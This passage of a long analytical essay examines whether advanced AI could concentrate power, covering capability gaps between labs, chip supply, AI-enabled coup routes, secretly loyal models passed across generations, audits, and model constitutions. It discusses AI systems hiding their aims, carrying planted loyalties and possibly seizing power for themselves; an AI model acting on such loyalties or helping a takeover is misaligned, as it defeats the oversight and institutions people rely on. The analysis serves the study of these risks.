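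The calculation with 20 developers also leaves out what the others could do after one of them failed. If one developer's AI system started attacking computer networks, 19 others with similar systems could help stop it. If a sole developer's system did the same, or its owner used it to seize power, nobody would have a comparable system to fight back with. But other developers' systems wouldn't help much against a virus that had already spread.

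The best case for dividing power makes an exception for a few dangers that nobody could contain afterward. Ball's principle of narrow collective action allows this, and so does the Ostroms' view that different problems need authorities of different sizes. A central body could screen DNA orders, for instance, without controlling who may train or sell AI models. But if dangerous uses need only an ordinary computer and a downloaded model, enforcing the exception would require mass surveillance, as would enforcing Bostrom's short list of forbidden acts.

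## Will one company or country pull far ahead?

Nineteen developers can help contain a twentieth only if their systems are nearly as good. At the end of 2026, the leading companies are close together. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, thinks their systems could end up far apart in capability even if no company falls further behind in time.

Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) starts from people's growing need for AI to protect them from AI. Software developers, for example, already rely on it to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. This works as long as defenders have systems about as good as the attackers'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will mean a much larger gap in capability.

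Cotra writes that if Anthropic were the leader, we might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude." The police and the army would depend on one company, whose AI might secretly answer to the chief executive. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military, which would give it a decisive strategic advantage. Cotra thinks this is plausible if progress is fast enough.

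### What a three-month lead is worth

METR compares AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models.

At that pace, a three-month lead is 0.83 doublings (3 ÷ 3.6), or a factor of about 1.8. When the follower's system can do 27-hour tasks, the leader's can do 48-hour ones. If progress ran ten times faster, task length would double every eleven days and three months would contain 8.3 doublings, a factor of about 320. With the follower at 27 hours, the leader's system could then do tasks of about 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

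| Pace of progress | Doubling time | Value of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| As in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 1.8 times |
| Twice as fast | 1.8 months | 3.2 times |
| Four times as fast | 0.9 months | 10 times |
| Ten times as fast | 0.36 months | 320 times |

The gap would take time to open. Suppose the leader's progress suddenly becomes ten times faster, and the follower's does the same three months later. The leader would be ahead by a factor of 10 after one month, 57 after two and 320 after three. After that, the factor would stay the same while both kept the same pace. Rivals would have weeks to react, and one that copied the leader's methods early could stop the gap from reaching its full size.

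These factors are also very sensitive to the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But a 10% change in either direction would put the factor in the last row of the table anywhere from about 190 to 610.

Task length is only a rough measure of power. METR's tasks are largely about software, and most have answers that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Winning a war or running a government probably depends more on that kind of judgment than on long programming tasks. A company whose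 AI could do tasks 320 times longer would also not immediately have more soldiers or factories.

The error could also go the other way, since even a small lead might be dangerous if it produced the first system that could break into every rival's network. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature. The table supports Cotra's claim that a lead grows when progress speeds up, but without such units it can't show when the lead becomes dangerous.

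### How close the leaders are

Open-weight models are a good test of how fast others catch up, because anyone can run them. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026) calculated how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the same score, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

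Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index and finds that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap looks wider on some measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) puts the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. The difference may arise because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen.

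A model that is months behind can still do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received them. So an attacker doesn't need the best model if the defenders are slow to update.

The top companies are even closer together. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the scores that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave in October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, the Chinese model Kimi scored 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53. Anthropic's three-point lead over a Chinese rival is too small to be a decisive advantage in public models.

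But a shorter lag is less reassuring if progress is speeding up. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1, an earlier Chinese model, was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. If the leaders' pace doubled in between, 64 days now bring as much progress as 128 days did before, so the gap in capability would be about the same even though the lag has halved.

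### What public scores leave out

All of these comparisons use models that the public can buy or download. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), says the acceleration is visible only when you count these private models. He also estimates that AI companies run their systems with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary customers use.

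The best outside look at a leading company so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

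In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to double overall progress. Better models come partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress on methods grows with the square root of labor. Labor must then speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

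The result depends heavily on weighting labor and experiments equally. If labor counted for two-thirds and experiments for one-third, the same improvement in methods would need only about three to five times as much labor. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which fits Cotra's estimate, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the findings mean AI research will probably be fully automated sooner, but he is less sure that they point to an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says a doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop AI labor from helping much. The shortage could still slow progress later, when there are many more ideas than chips to test them on. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege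 Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

OpenAI's data also suggest acceleration. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it further for particular skills, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's figures for 13 models on a sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

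The sudden change may have a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. If so, the steep fall is a one-time catch-up and should soon slow down. Broader measures of capability haven't jumped in the same way. METR's tentative explanation for this gap is that models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

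Google DeepMind has given two different impressions of how much AI helps it build new AI. In October it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

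Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, even a lot of help from AI might only keep progress at its old pace. Things may also have changed between October and November. A laboratory's executives also have an obvious reason to praise its tools.

A company can speed up without pulling away from its rivals. If Anthropic had doubled its pace in October 2025 and Google and OpenAI had not, Anthropic would have gained a year's progress on them, measured at the old pace, by October 2026. The public scores don't seem to show a gap that large. Either the others sped up too, or Anthropic's gain was smaller than METR estimates, or much of it is in models that Anthropic hasn't released.

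### Computing power and who controls it

The clearest gap is between countries, in chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

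Two data centers are too few to compare two countries, but national figures also show a US lead. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15%. China is shorter of good chips than of buildings or electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China, against 56 in the United States. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

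Chinese companies have partly made up for this by renting chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report, puts the rented capacity at the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast may be too high, because Washington and US laboratories moved in November to cut off rented chips, smuggled chips and the use of American models' outputs for training (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

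Automating research would make the chip gap matter more. In Cotra's formula, a country with the same research labor as its rival but a fifth of the computing power makes about 45% as much progress on methods. China can supply that labor now because, according to Segal, it trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers. But once AI systems do most of the research, research labor will also depend on chips. A country with a fifth of the chips would then have a fifth of both inputs and make about 20% as much progress.

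The same dependence on chips gives other countries some power over a leader. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced chips using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. If an American laboratory seemed about to dominate, these countries could refuse to supply it unless it shared access or accepted inspections. Segal writes that middle powers are already looking for an advantage in some part of the supply chain.

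This threat has several weaknesses. Stopping deliveries would not disable the chips the leader already had. If software were improving ten times as fast as today, a few months with those chips might be enough. Better methods would also let the leader do more with each chip. The suppliers would have to act together, even though each would lose its best customer and Taiwan relies on the United States for protection against China.

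The leader might eventually replace its suppliers. Somala and Bye think US export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, which suggests that replacing suppliers is slow when humans do the research. Advanced AI could speed this up. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) measures the speed of an AI takeoff partly by how many years of ordinary progress in physical technology would fit into one calendar year. If that number were ten, a leader could do a decade of chip research in a year, though it would still have to build the factories. The suppliers' threat is therefore most useful early, when other governments are least sure that they need it.

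### Cotra's two remedies

One way to limit a leader is to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and a tighter race would leave less time to make the systems safe. She is more interested in two rules for whoever leads.

One proposal would require companies to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally, so that a company's rivals could defend themselves with the same model it might use against them. But some models may be too dangerous to sell to everyone, and if a company or a government chose the buyers, it would also decide who could defend themselves. A company could also set a price that few could afford. Even buyers with full access would have far less computing power than the company to run the model on.

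Timing would also be a problem, because a company has to test a model before selling it, and a government may delay the release further. If progress were ten times faster, then after one month of testing the company would have a model that could handle tasks about seven times as long as any model outsiders could buy. Banning internal use during the tests would close the gap, but the company would lose that month of research, while a foreign rival might not.

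Cotra's other rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them differently. The rule would help even if one company stayed far ahead, because a law-abiding model would not help its owner seize power illegally.

That depends on alignment working and the law being clear. Two courts disagreed in 2026 about the government's treatment of Anthropic, and a model trained to obey the law would need a way to decide which to follow. The law may also permit a lot of concentration, such as through buying up competitors or winning every government contract. And if the same party controlled the legislature and the courts, a model that obeyed the law would strengthen that party.

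Both rules need an outside inspector, as Cotra says. This has some precedent. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes gaining access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but METR did not have unrestricted access in its later study of Anthropic. An inspector enforcing Cotra's rules would need to find a model the company wanted to hide, or a secret loyalty someone had trained into a model, which is much harder than studying what a company agrees to show.

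### Measurements that would settle the question

After a delay of a few months to protect their secrets, companies could publish the date they first used each model internally and its score on a shared set of private tests. Outsiders could then calculate the gap between the leaders' internal models instead of the gap between their products. The tests would need to include work without easily checked answers, because Epoch AI finds the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easier to check.

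Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to compare pretraining loss and released OpenAI's figures as a first step in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But this loss doesn't measure what a model learns in later training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that even at a fixed loss, open-weight models improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies' numbers are hard to compare because they use different training data and split up text differently. Companies would at least have to use the same test text and correct for these differences.

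It would also help to know whether progress can keep accelerating without more chips. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) asks companies to publish data on how fast their training methods are becoming more efficient. If those gains kept speeding up while a company's computing power stayed flat, its chip suppliers would soon have little leverage over it. If the gains slowed, chips would still limit progress and rivals would have more time to catch up.

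With these figures, anyone could multiply a follower's lag by the current pace of progress to see whether the capability gap was growing. If progress became ten times faster, a follower now three months behind would have to cut its lag to about nine days to keep the gap the same.

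## Does AI free rulers from needing other people?

Keeping companies and countries at similar levels of AI capability wouldn't stop a ruler from using AI against his own people. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs AI that can do the jobs of the people who might refuse to help him, even if it is no better than China's.

Advanced AI could weaken two things that have limited how much any one ruler can command. Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who may stop cooperating. They also have to keep a large organization working toward one aim, which is hard because its members have their own aims and know things the ruler doesn't.

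### Soldiers who can refuse

Refusing a ruler's order stops him only if he has nobody else to carry it out. In August 1991, Soviet officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms detained him and sent tanks into Moscow. They wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Two years earlier, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. The government removed him, and his troops went in under other officers.

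Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove even this unreliable check. They mean AI that beats the best human experts at hacking, political strategy and weapons design, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. Such AI was far beyond what existed at the time. They describe three risk factors.

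One danger is AI that openly obeys a single leader. A general has to earn soldiers' loyalty and keep it, but a developer could train loyalty into a machine and then copy it. Forethought imagines an army buying robot soldiers in a hurry during a standoff with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out his illegal orders. He wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

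Another is secret loyalty. Suppose a chief executive replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that obey him, and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until the army buys systems that will turn against the government on his order. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, though Forethought says this deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025. An inspector whose own AI was much weaker than the company's might miss more advanced deception.

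The last is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might keep the AI that is best at hacking and planning to themselves. They could then hack into robots the army had already deployed, build weapons without employing anyone who might tell the press, or plant loyalties that nobody else could detect. If everybody had this AI, people could use it to keep each other in check.

If armies are slow to adopt robots, that would give some protection against coups that use them. But a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could still use it to plan an ordinary coup.

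### A state that doesn't need its taxpayers

Rulers have also needed people to work and pay taxes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence without a coup, as AI takes over more of the work. They say states, economies and cultures have served human interests only because they couldn't thrive without human participation. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has much less reason to care what its citizens want.

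They don't expect this to be easy to stop, because losses in one area make losses in another more likely. Voters might ask the government to protect their jobs, for example, but companies that replaced their workers would have more money to spend on lobbying and changing public opinion. A company that kept its workers out of principle would lose business to those that didn't.

Oil states are a rough comparison, because oil revenue makes a government less dependent on taxpayers. Saudi Arabia and Qatar get much of their revenue from oil and gas, and neither has ever had an elected national government. Norway also grew rich on oil but stayed one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it already had a strong parliament when it found the oil in 1969. So institutions can outlast a government's dependence on taxpayers, at least for some decades. But Norway still needs people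 to staff its army, courts and oil platforms, and no country has yet had a government that needs its citizens for almost nothing.

Gradual disempowerment might not help rulers much either. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push decision-makers at every level, presumably including presidents, to hand their work over to AI. Their argument is a reason to think most people will lose power, but it doesn't show that one person will gain it.

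### The resistance game when resistance fails

In Weingast's resistance game, the ruler respects the limits on his power because groups A and B can remove him if they act together. Suppose robot police now keep him in power even when both groups resist. His payoff in that case is 3 instead of 0. Each group still loses 1 by resisting, and B no longer recovers the 3 that the ruler took.

| What happens | Ruler | A | B |
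|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler respects the limits | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| The ruler encroaches on B and nobody resists | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| The ruler encroaches and only B resists | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| The ruler encroaches and only A resists | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| The ruler encroaches and both resist | 3 | 7 | 4 |

The ruler always does better by encroaching, because he gets 3 whatever A and B do and only 2 if he respects the limits. Playing the game every year doesn't change this, because resistance the next year wouldn't reduce what he gets. A and B each lose 1 whenever they resist, so both do best by giving in. Even a constitution that specified exactly when to resist wouldn't change that.

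A ruler can gain by encroaching even if joint resistance might defeat him. If resistance succeeds with probability p, encroaching gives him 3(1 − p) on average, which is more than the 2 he gets by not encroaching whenever p is below one-third. Below that same threshold, B prefers to submit even if A would help it resist, since submitting gives B 5 and resisting gives it 4 + 3p on average. If the ruler expected to be executed if he lost, so that losing gave him −7 instead of 0, he would gain by encroaching only when p was below 10%.

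AI could also make resistance easier. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' own past statements. That would help A and B agree on what the ruler had done, which was the hard part of the original game. But in the new table, they would do best by submitting even if they agreed completely, because better information doesn't help people who no longer have any way to hurt the ruler.

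### The engineers a dictator can't fire

A ruler who replaced his soldiers and officials with machines would still need people to look after the machines, and the political scientist Seva Gunitsky thinks this undermines the plan. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) describes an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier about why dictators find AI attractive. Capable subordinates are dangerous to a dictator, since a general who wins wars can also lead a coup. Dictators therefore often appoint loyal but mediocre people, and their states are run badly. AI might let dictators watch capable people more closely, or do without them.

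Some governments have started giving AI work that officials would otherwise do. China's Zero Trust system searched over 150 official databases for signs of corruption and identified 8,700 officials as suspects. It worked well enough that officials pushed back, and local governments began withdrawing it in 2019. In 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would run half of federal government operations within two years.

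But the engineers who maintain these systems can decide which threats the ruler sees, and he can't judge their work. Gunitsky calls them digital praetorians, after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes chose new ones. During a revolt, they could delay warnings by a few hours. The Russian government seems to know how much it depends on such people. When technology workers began leaving in 2022, it gave them deferments from conscription and subsidized their mortgages.

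Most autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the Emirates' giant new data center, so the US government could have some say over a Gulf monarchy's AI-run bureaucracy. In June 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models for every customer until the end of the month.

A ruler with an automated state might depend on a few dozen particular engineers, whereas a king can replace any one soldier. That dependence would be a check on the ruler, but it may do little for everyone else. The engineers could bargain well for themselves and, like the supporters at court in Myerson's model, might be content for the ruler to rob the rest of the country.

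The check would also disappear if AI learned to maintain itself. Gunitsky doubts that it will in the foreseeable future, but AI already does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. If AI did maintain itself, the ruler would depend on it instead of on people. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because he couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI was misaligned, he might have seized power for the AI instead of for himself.

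### One president and 400 agencies

Even loyal subordinates are hard to direct when there are millions of them. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture that the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) republished, argues that this difficulty has protected Americans from their presidents more than people realize. Rozenshtein, a law professor, found when he worked in the Justice Department that civil servants had a great deal of freedom because nobody could keep track of them all.

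The lecture describes five ways in which AI could increase a president's power. In the most dramatic, AI could act as the president's proxy throughout the executive branch. An abstract from the Law and Technology Workshop says AI would monitor whether agencies were following the president's wishes and build those wishes into countless small decisions. For example, a model trained on the president's orders and speeches might give an official a recommendation on a factory permit. The White House could see the same day which officials had ignored such recommendations. A response in Lawfare discusses Rozenshtein's name for such a model, "TrumpGPT."

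The other four would widen what a president can do with that control:

- AI-assisted attacks could make emergencies almost permanent. A cyberattack might last 48 hours, but the surveillance that the president ordered in response could stay.
- Automated enforcement could catch every visa overstay or minor tax error. Congress wrote harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore most small violations.
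- The government could send each citizen personalized propaganda, in such volume that critics would struggle to get anyone's attention.
- Military AI could make decisions that Congress and the courts can't review, because the systems are secret, hard to understand and very fast.

Madison's defense of divided power relied on emergencies being rare, so the prospect of a permanent emergency is especially worrying. Hadshar, quoted by Qureshi, makes the broader point that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, and a large enough AI workforce might get around them.

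Automated enforcement could in principle also restrain a president, because he couldn't spare his friends if the law applied to everyone. But he would probably choose which laws to automate, and could start with the ones his opponents break.

Rozenshtein thinks all five are possible with today's tools or those of the next few years. The US government is adopting AI quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* cites an official inventory from April 2026 that lists 3,611 AI uses across the executive branch, 1,818 of them deployed or being tested. The inventory doesn't show that the president controls agencies through AI, because an agency that uses AI to summarize documents isn't taking orders from the president's model.

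Some of the slowness that AI would remove is also waste. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* accepts that helping a president carry out his policies has significant benefits. Voters elected him, and officials who stall a lawful policy are not defending the constitution. But slowness obstructs unlawful orders as well as lawful ones, so a government that gets rid of it needs another way to stop the unlawful ones.

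### Copies with the same aims

A president's trouble with his agencies is one case of a general problem with large organizations. Size has advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more customers. But employees also compete for promotion, hide bad news and need supervision, and these problems grow faster than the number of employees. At some size they outweigh the advantages. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no company today earns as much as 1% of world output. The computer scientist Wei Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that AI could largely solve the problems that come with size.

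If all the workers were copies of one AI system that faithfully served the chief executive, nearly all the costs of conflicting aims would disappear, because the copies would have no careers to protect and no reason to lie to each other. Dai couldn't see why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy if output were all that mattered. A country might therefore nationalize its industries, put a single AI in charge and outcompete countries that refused to do the same.

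How much larger an organization can grow when its workers' aims no longer conflict depends on how much of its friction those conflicts cause. Suppose each worker produces 100 a year and each pair of workers loses 0.1 a year to friction. With n workers there are about n²/2 pairs, so the organization's surplus is about 100n − 0.05n², which is largest when n is 1,000. Beyond that size, each new worker adds more friction than output. If three-quarters of the friction came from conflicting aims, removing that part would reduce the loss per pair to 0.025 and raise the best size to 4,000. The organization would still stop growing there. It could grow without limit only if conflicting aims caused all the friction.

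Rulers also need other people for what they know. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that an economy runs on details that no central planner has, such as which cargo ship is about to leave half empty. Copies of an AI wouldn't know these details just because they shared a goal.

They might still handle the problem better than Soviet planners did. Soviet factory managers hid spare capacity so that Moscow would set them easier targets, and a loyal AI in the factory would have no reason to do that. It could also act on local knowledge without asking headquarters. Hayek's argument shows that decisions should often be made locally, but if local copies of an AI could make them on a ruler's behalf, it wouldn't show that ownership or power had to be divided too. Customers and suppliers outside the organization would still have reasons to hide what they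 knew, though. And if one AI ran everything, no competitor could show a better way.

Copies also share mistakes. If a ministry issues a disastrous order and each of 1,000 officials independently has a 1% chance of noticing the problem, the chance that at least one notices is over 99.99%. If 1,000 copies of one model read the order instead and all reason in the same way, the chance is about 1%. Real copies would do somewhat better because they would work in different places with different information. The ministry could also use several different models, but this might bring back some of the disagreement that Dai hoped to eliminate.

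Security is probably the most serious weakness for a ruler who relies on AI. A trick that fools one copy of a model may fool every copy, so an army that runs on a single model could fall to a single attack. Forethought lists hacking as one of the main routes to an AI-enabled coup. Dictators have long protected themselves from ordinary coups by keeping a separate guard that can fight the army, and a cautious ruler might buy robots from two suppliers for the same reason. He would lose some efficiency, and his opponents would have two systems to take over instead of one.

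These objections weaken Dai's claim, but the weaker version still matters. Organizations made up of AI could probably grow much larger than today's companies and ministries, and a single leader could direct more of what they do. Whether the best size would be a whole country depends on how much friction remains once everyone shares the same aims, and nobody has measured that.

### How likely is rule by a few?

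The most detailed recent estimate comes from *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter by a writer who uses the name nonplus. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment. Someone who thought superintelligence was 80% likely to arrive, and alignment 50% likely to be solved if it did, would get an overall figure of about 9% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23), leaving out cases where those assumptions fail.

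Heads of government play a part in most of the 23%. The two most likely routes are an autocracy moving ahead of the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. The routes in which company leaders act on their own add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company's government can watch and stop it, the reason Forethought gives in its note on world government.

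These figures are nonplus's judgments, based partly on overall impressions and partly on a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges. Small changes in such inputs can change the result a lot. If a takeover needed four steps and each had a 60% chance of success, the takeover would have a 13% chance of succeeding. At 70% each, it would have a 24% chance.

Forecasts of how a president would behave toward an AI company are also political, which is some reason to trust them less than technical forecasts. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known set of predictions by Daniel Kokotajlo. The predictions about technology mostly came true, but those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't.

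The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total because others can examine the reasoning behind it. If one company secretly gained control of the army's AI, governments might lose their power to stop companies, and Forethought thinks company leaders are the people most likely to plant secret loyalties. The cutoff of 25 also affects the result. A ruling committee of 30 wouldn't count, although most people would hardly notice the difference.

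### Machines that say no

If human refusal has been an important check, developers could train AI to refuse as well. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes this approach. It says that people who seized power illegitimately have needed "many hands," and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those hands. Claude should refuse to help with such seizures, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution also flatly forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power stays accountable to courts or elections, and whether the people involved act openly.

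OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, relies less on the model's own conscience. In the 2025 version, OpenAI committed to keeping people in control of AI and ruled out using its models for mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and includes human agency among the other values.

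In the resistance game, robot police that refused illegal orders would bring the ruler's payoff back toward 0 when both groups resisted. They might stop him even when nobody resisted. AI models that follow the law could restrain both a head of state and a company with a large lead.

But a model may not know that it is helping with a coup. If an official asks for a list of judges' home addresses, the official could be planning to protect the judges or to arrest them. A leader can split a plan into harmless-looking parts and use another AI to write a legal justification for each. In a constitutional crisis, courts and officials may disagree about what the law is. Armies might also be reluctant to buy weapons that can refuse orders, since a mistaken refusal could lose a battle.

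Forethought therefore recommends other protections. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and no one should control enough of it to stage a coup alone. Developers should share their best systems with several independent parties. If these included the legislature, the courts and the opposition, each would have a better chance of spotting an illegal plan and organizing against it. But they would need enough computing power to run the systems, and a president could try to cut off their access when they needed it most.

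Audits could look for secret loyalties by examining a model, its training data and the code that trained it, but their reliability depends on the auditors' independence. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, describes a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives and President Trump signed at the White House on September 29. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone. A chief executive who controlled the board could therefore choose the auditors who check whether a model is secretly loyal to that executive.

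All these protections depend on who can change them. Anthropic can rewrite Claude's constitution, which covers only its general-access models, and the company says some of its specialized models don't fully fit it. OpenAI can change the boundaries in its Model Spec. A government might order either company to supply a version without the limits, or might train its own. Bodin thought the power to make law included every other power, and the power to retrain a model is similar, because if one person holds it, the model's refusals last only as long as that person wants them to.

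Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections while seizing power, but points out that some, such as government oversight of a company, are not under any one person's control. Removing the others would take time and might alert people. A president who deleted the rule against helping with coups would have to explain why, at least if anyone outside his circle could see the change.

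A stronger rule would require several bodies to approve any new version of the army's AI, perhaps the defense ministry, a committee of the legislature and a court. Each would hold a separate digital key, and the machines would reject any update that lacked one of the three keys. The hardware itself would need to enforce this, because a ruler could replace any officials who did the checking. The three bodies would also have to stay independent of one another. A government can take control of such bodies while the formal rules stay in place, as South Africa's did in the 1950s by packing the Senate and the highest court.

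## What became of states that shared sovereignty

The Holy Roman Empire, Poland–Lithuania, the Dutch Republic, the United States and the European Union have all relied on rules that require several bodies to agree before anyone can act. Together these unions offer about a thousand years of experience with such rules, and the same four questions apply to each.

| | Who could block a decision? | Who held the armed force? | Who settled disputes? | What ended or changed it? |
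|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holy Roman Empire (reformed in 1495, dissolved in 1806) | The emperor, the electors or the other princes | Mostly the princes | Two imperial courts | Napoleon |
| Poland–Lithuania (1569–1795) | Any one deputy | A small army and nobles' private troops | Noble courts and armed leagues | Three neighbors divided it |
| Dutch Republic (1579–1795) | Any province, on paper | A common army that each province paid for separately | The stadtholder, or bargaining | A French invasion |
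| United States (since 1781) | At first a few states; since 1789 either house of Congress or, usually, the president | The states at first, later mainly the center | The Supreme Court | A new constitution, then civil war |
| European Union (since 1952) | One member on some matters, a large minority on others | The members | The Court of Justice and national courts | It survives, but Britain left in 2020 |

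### Madison's case against confederations

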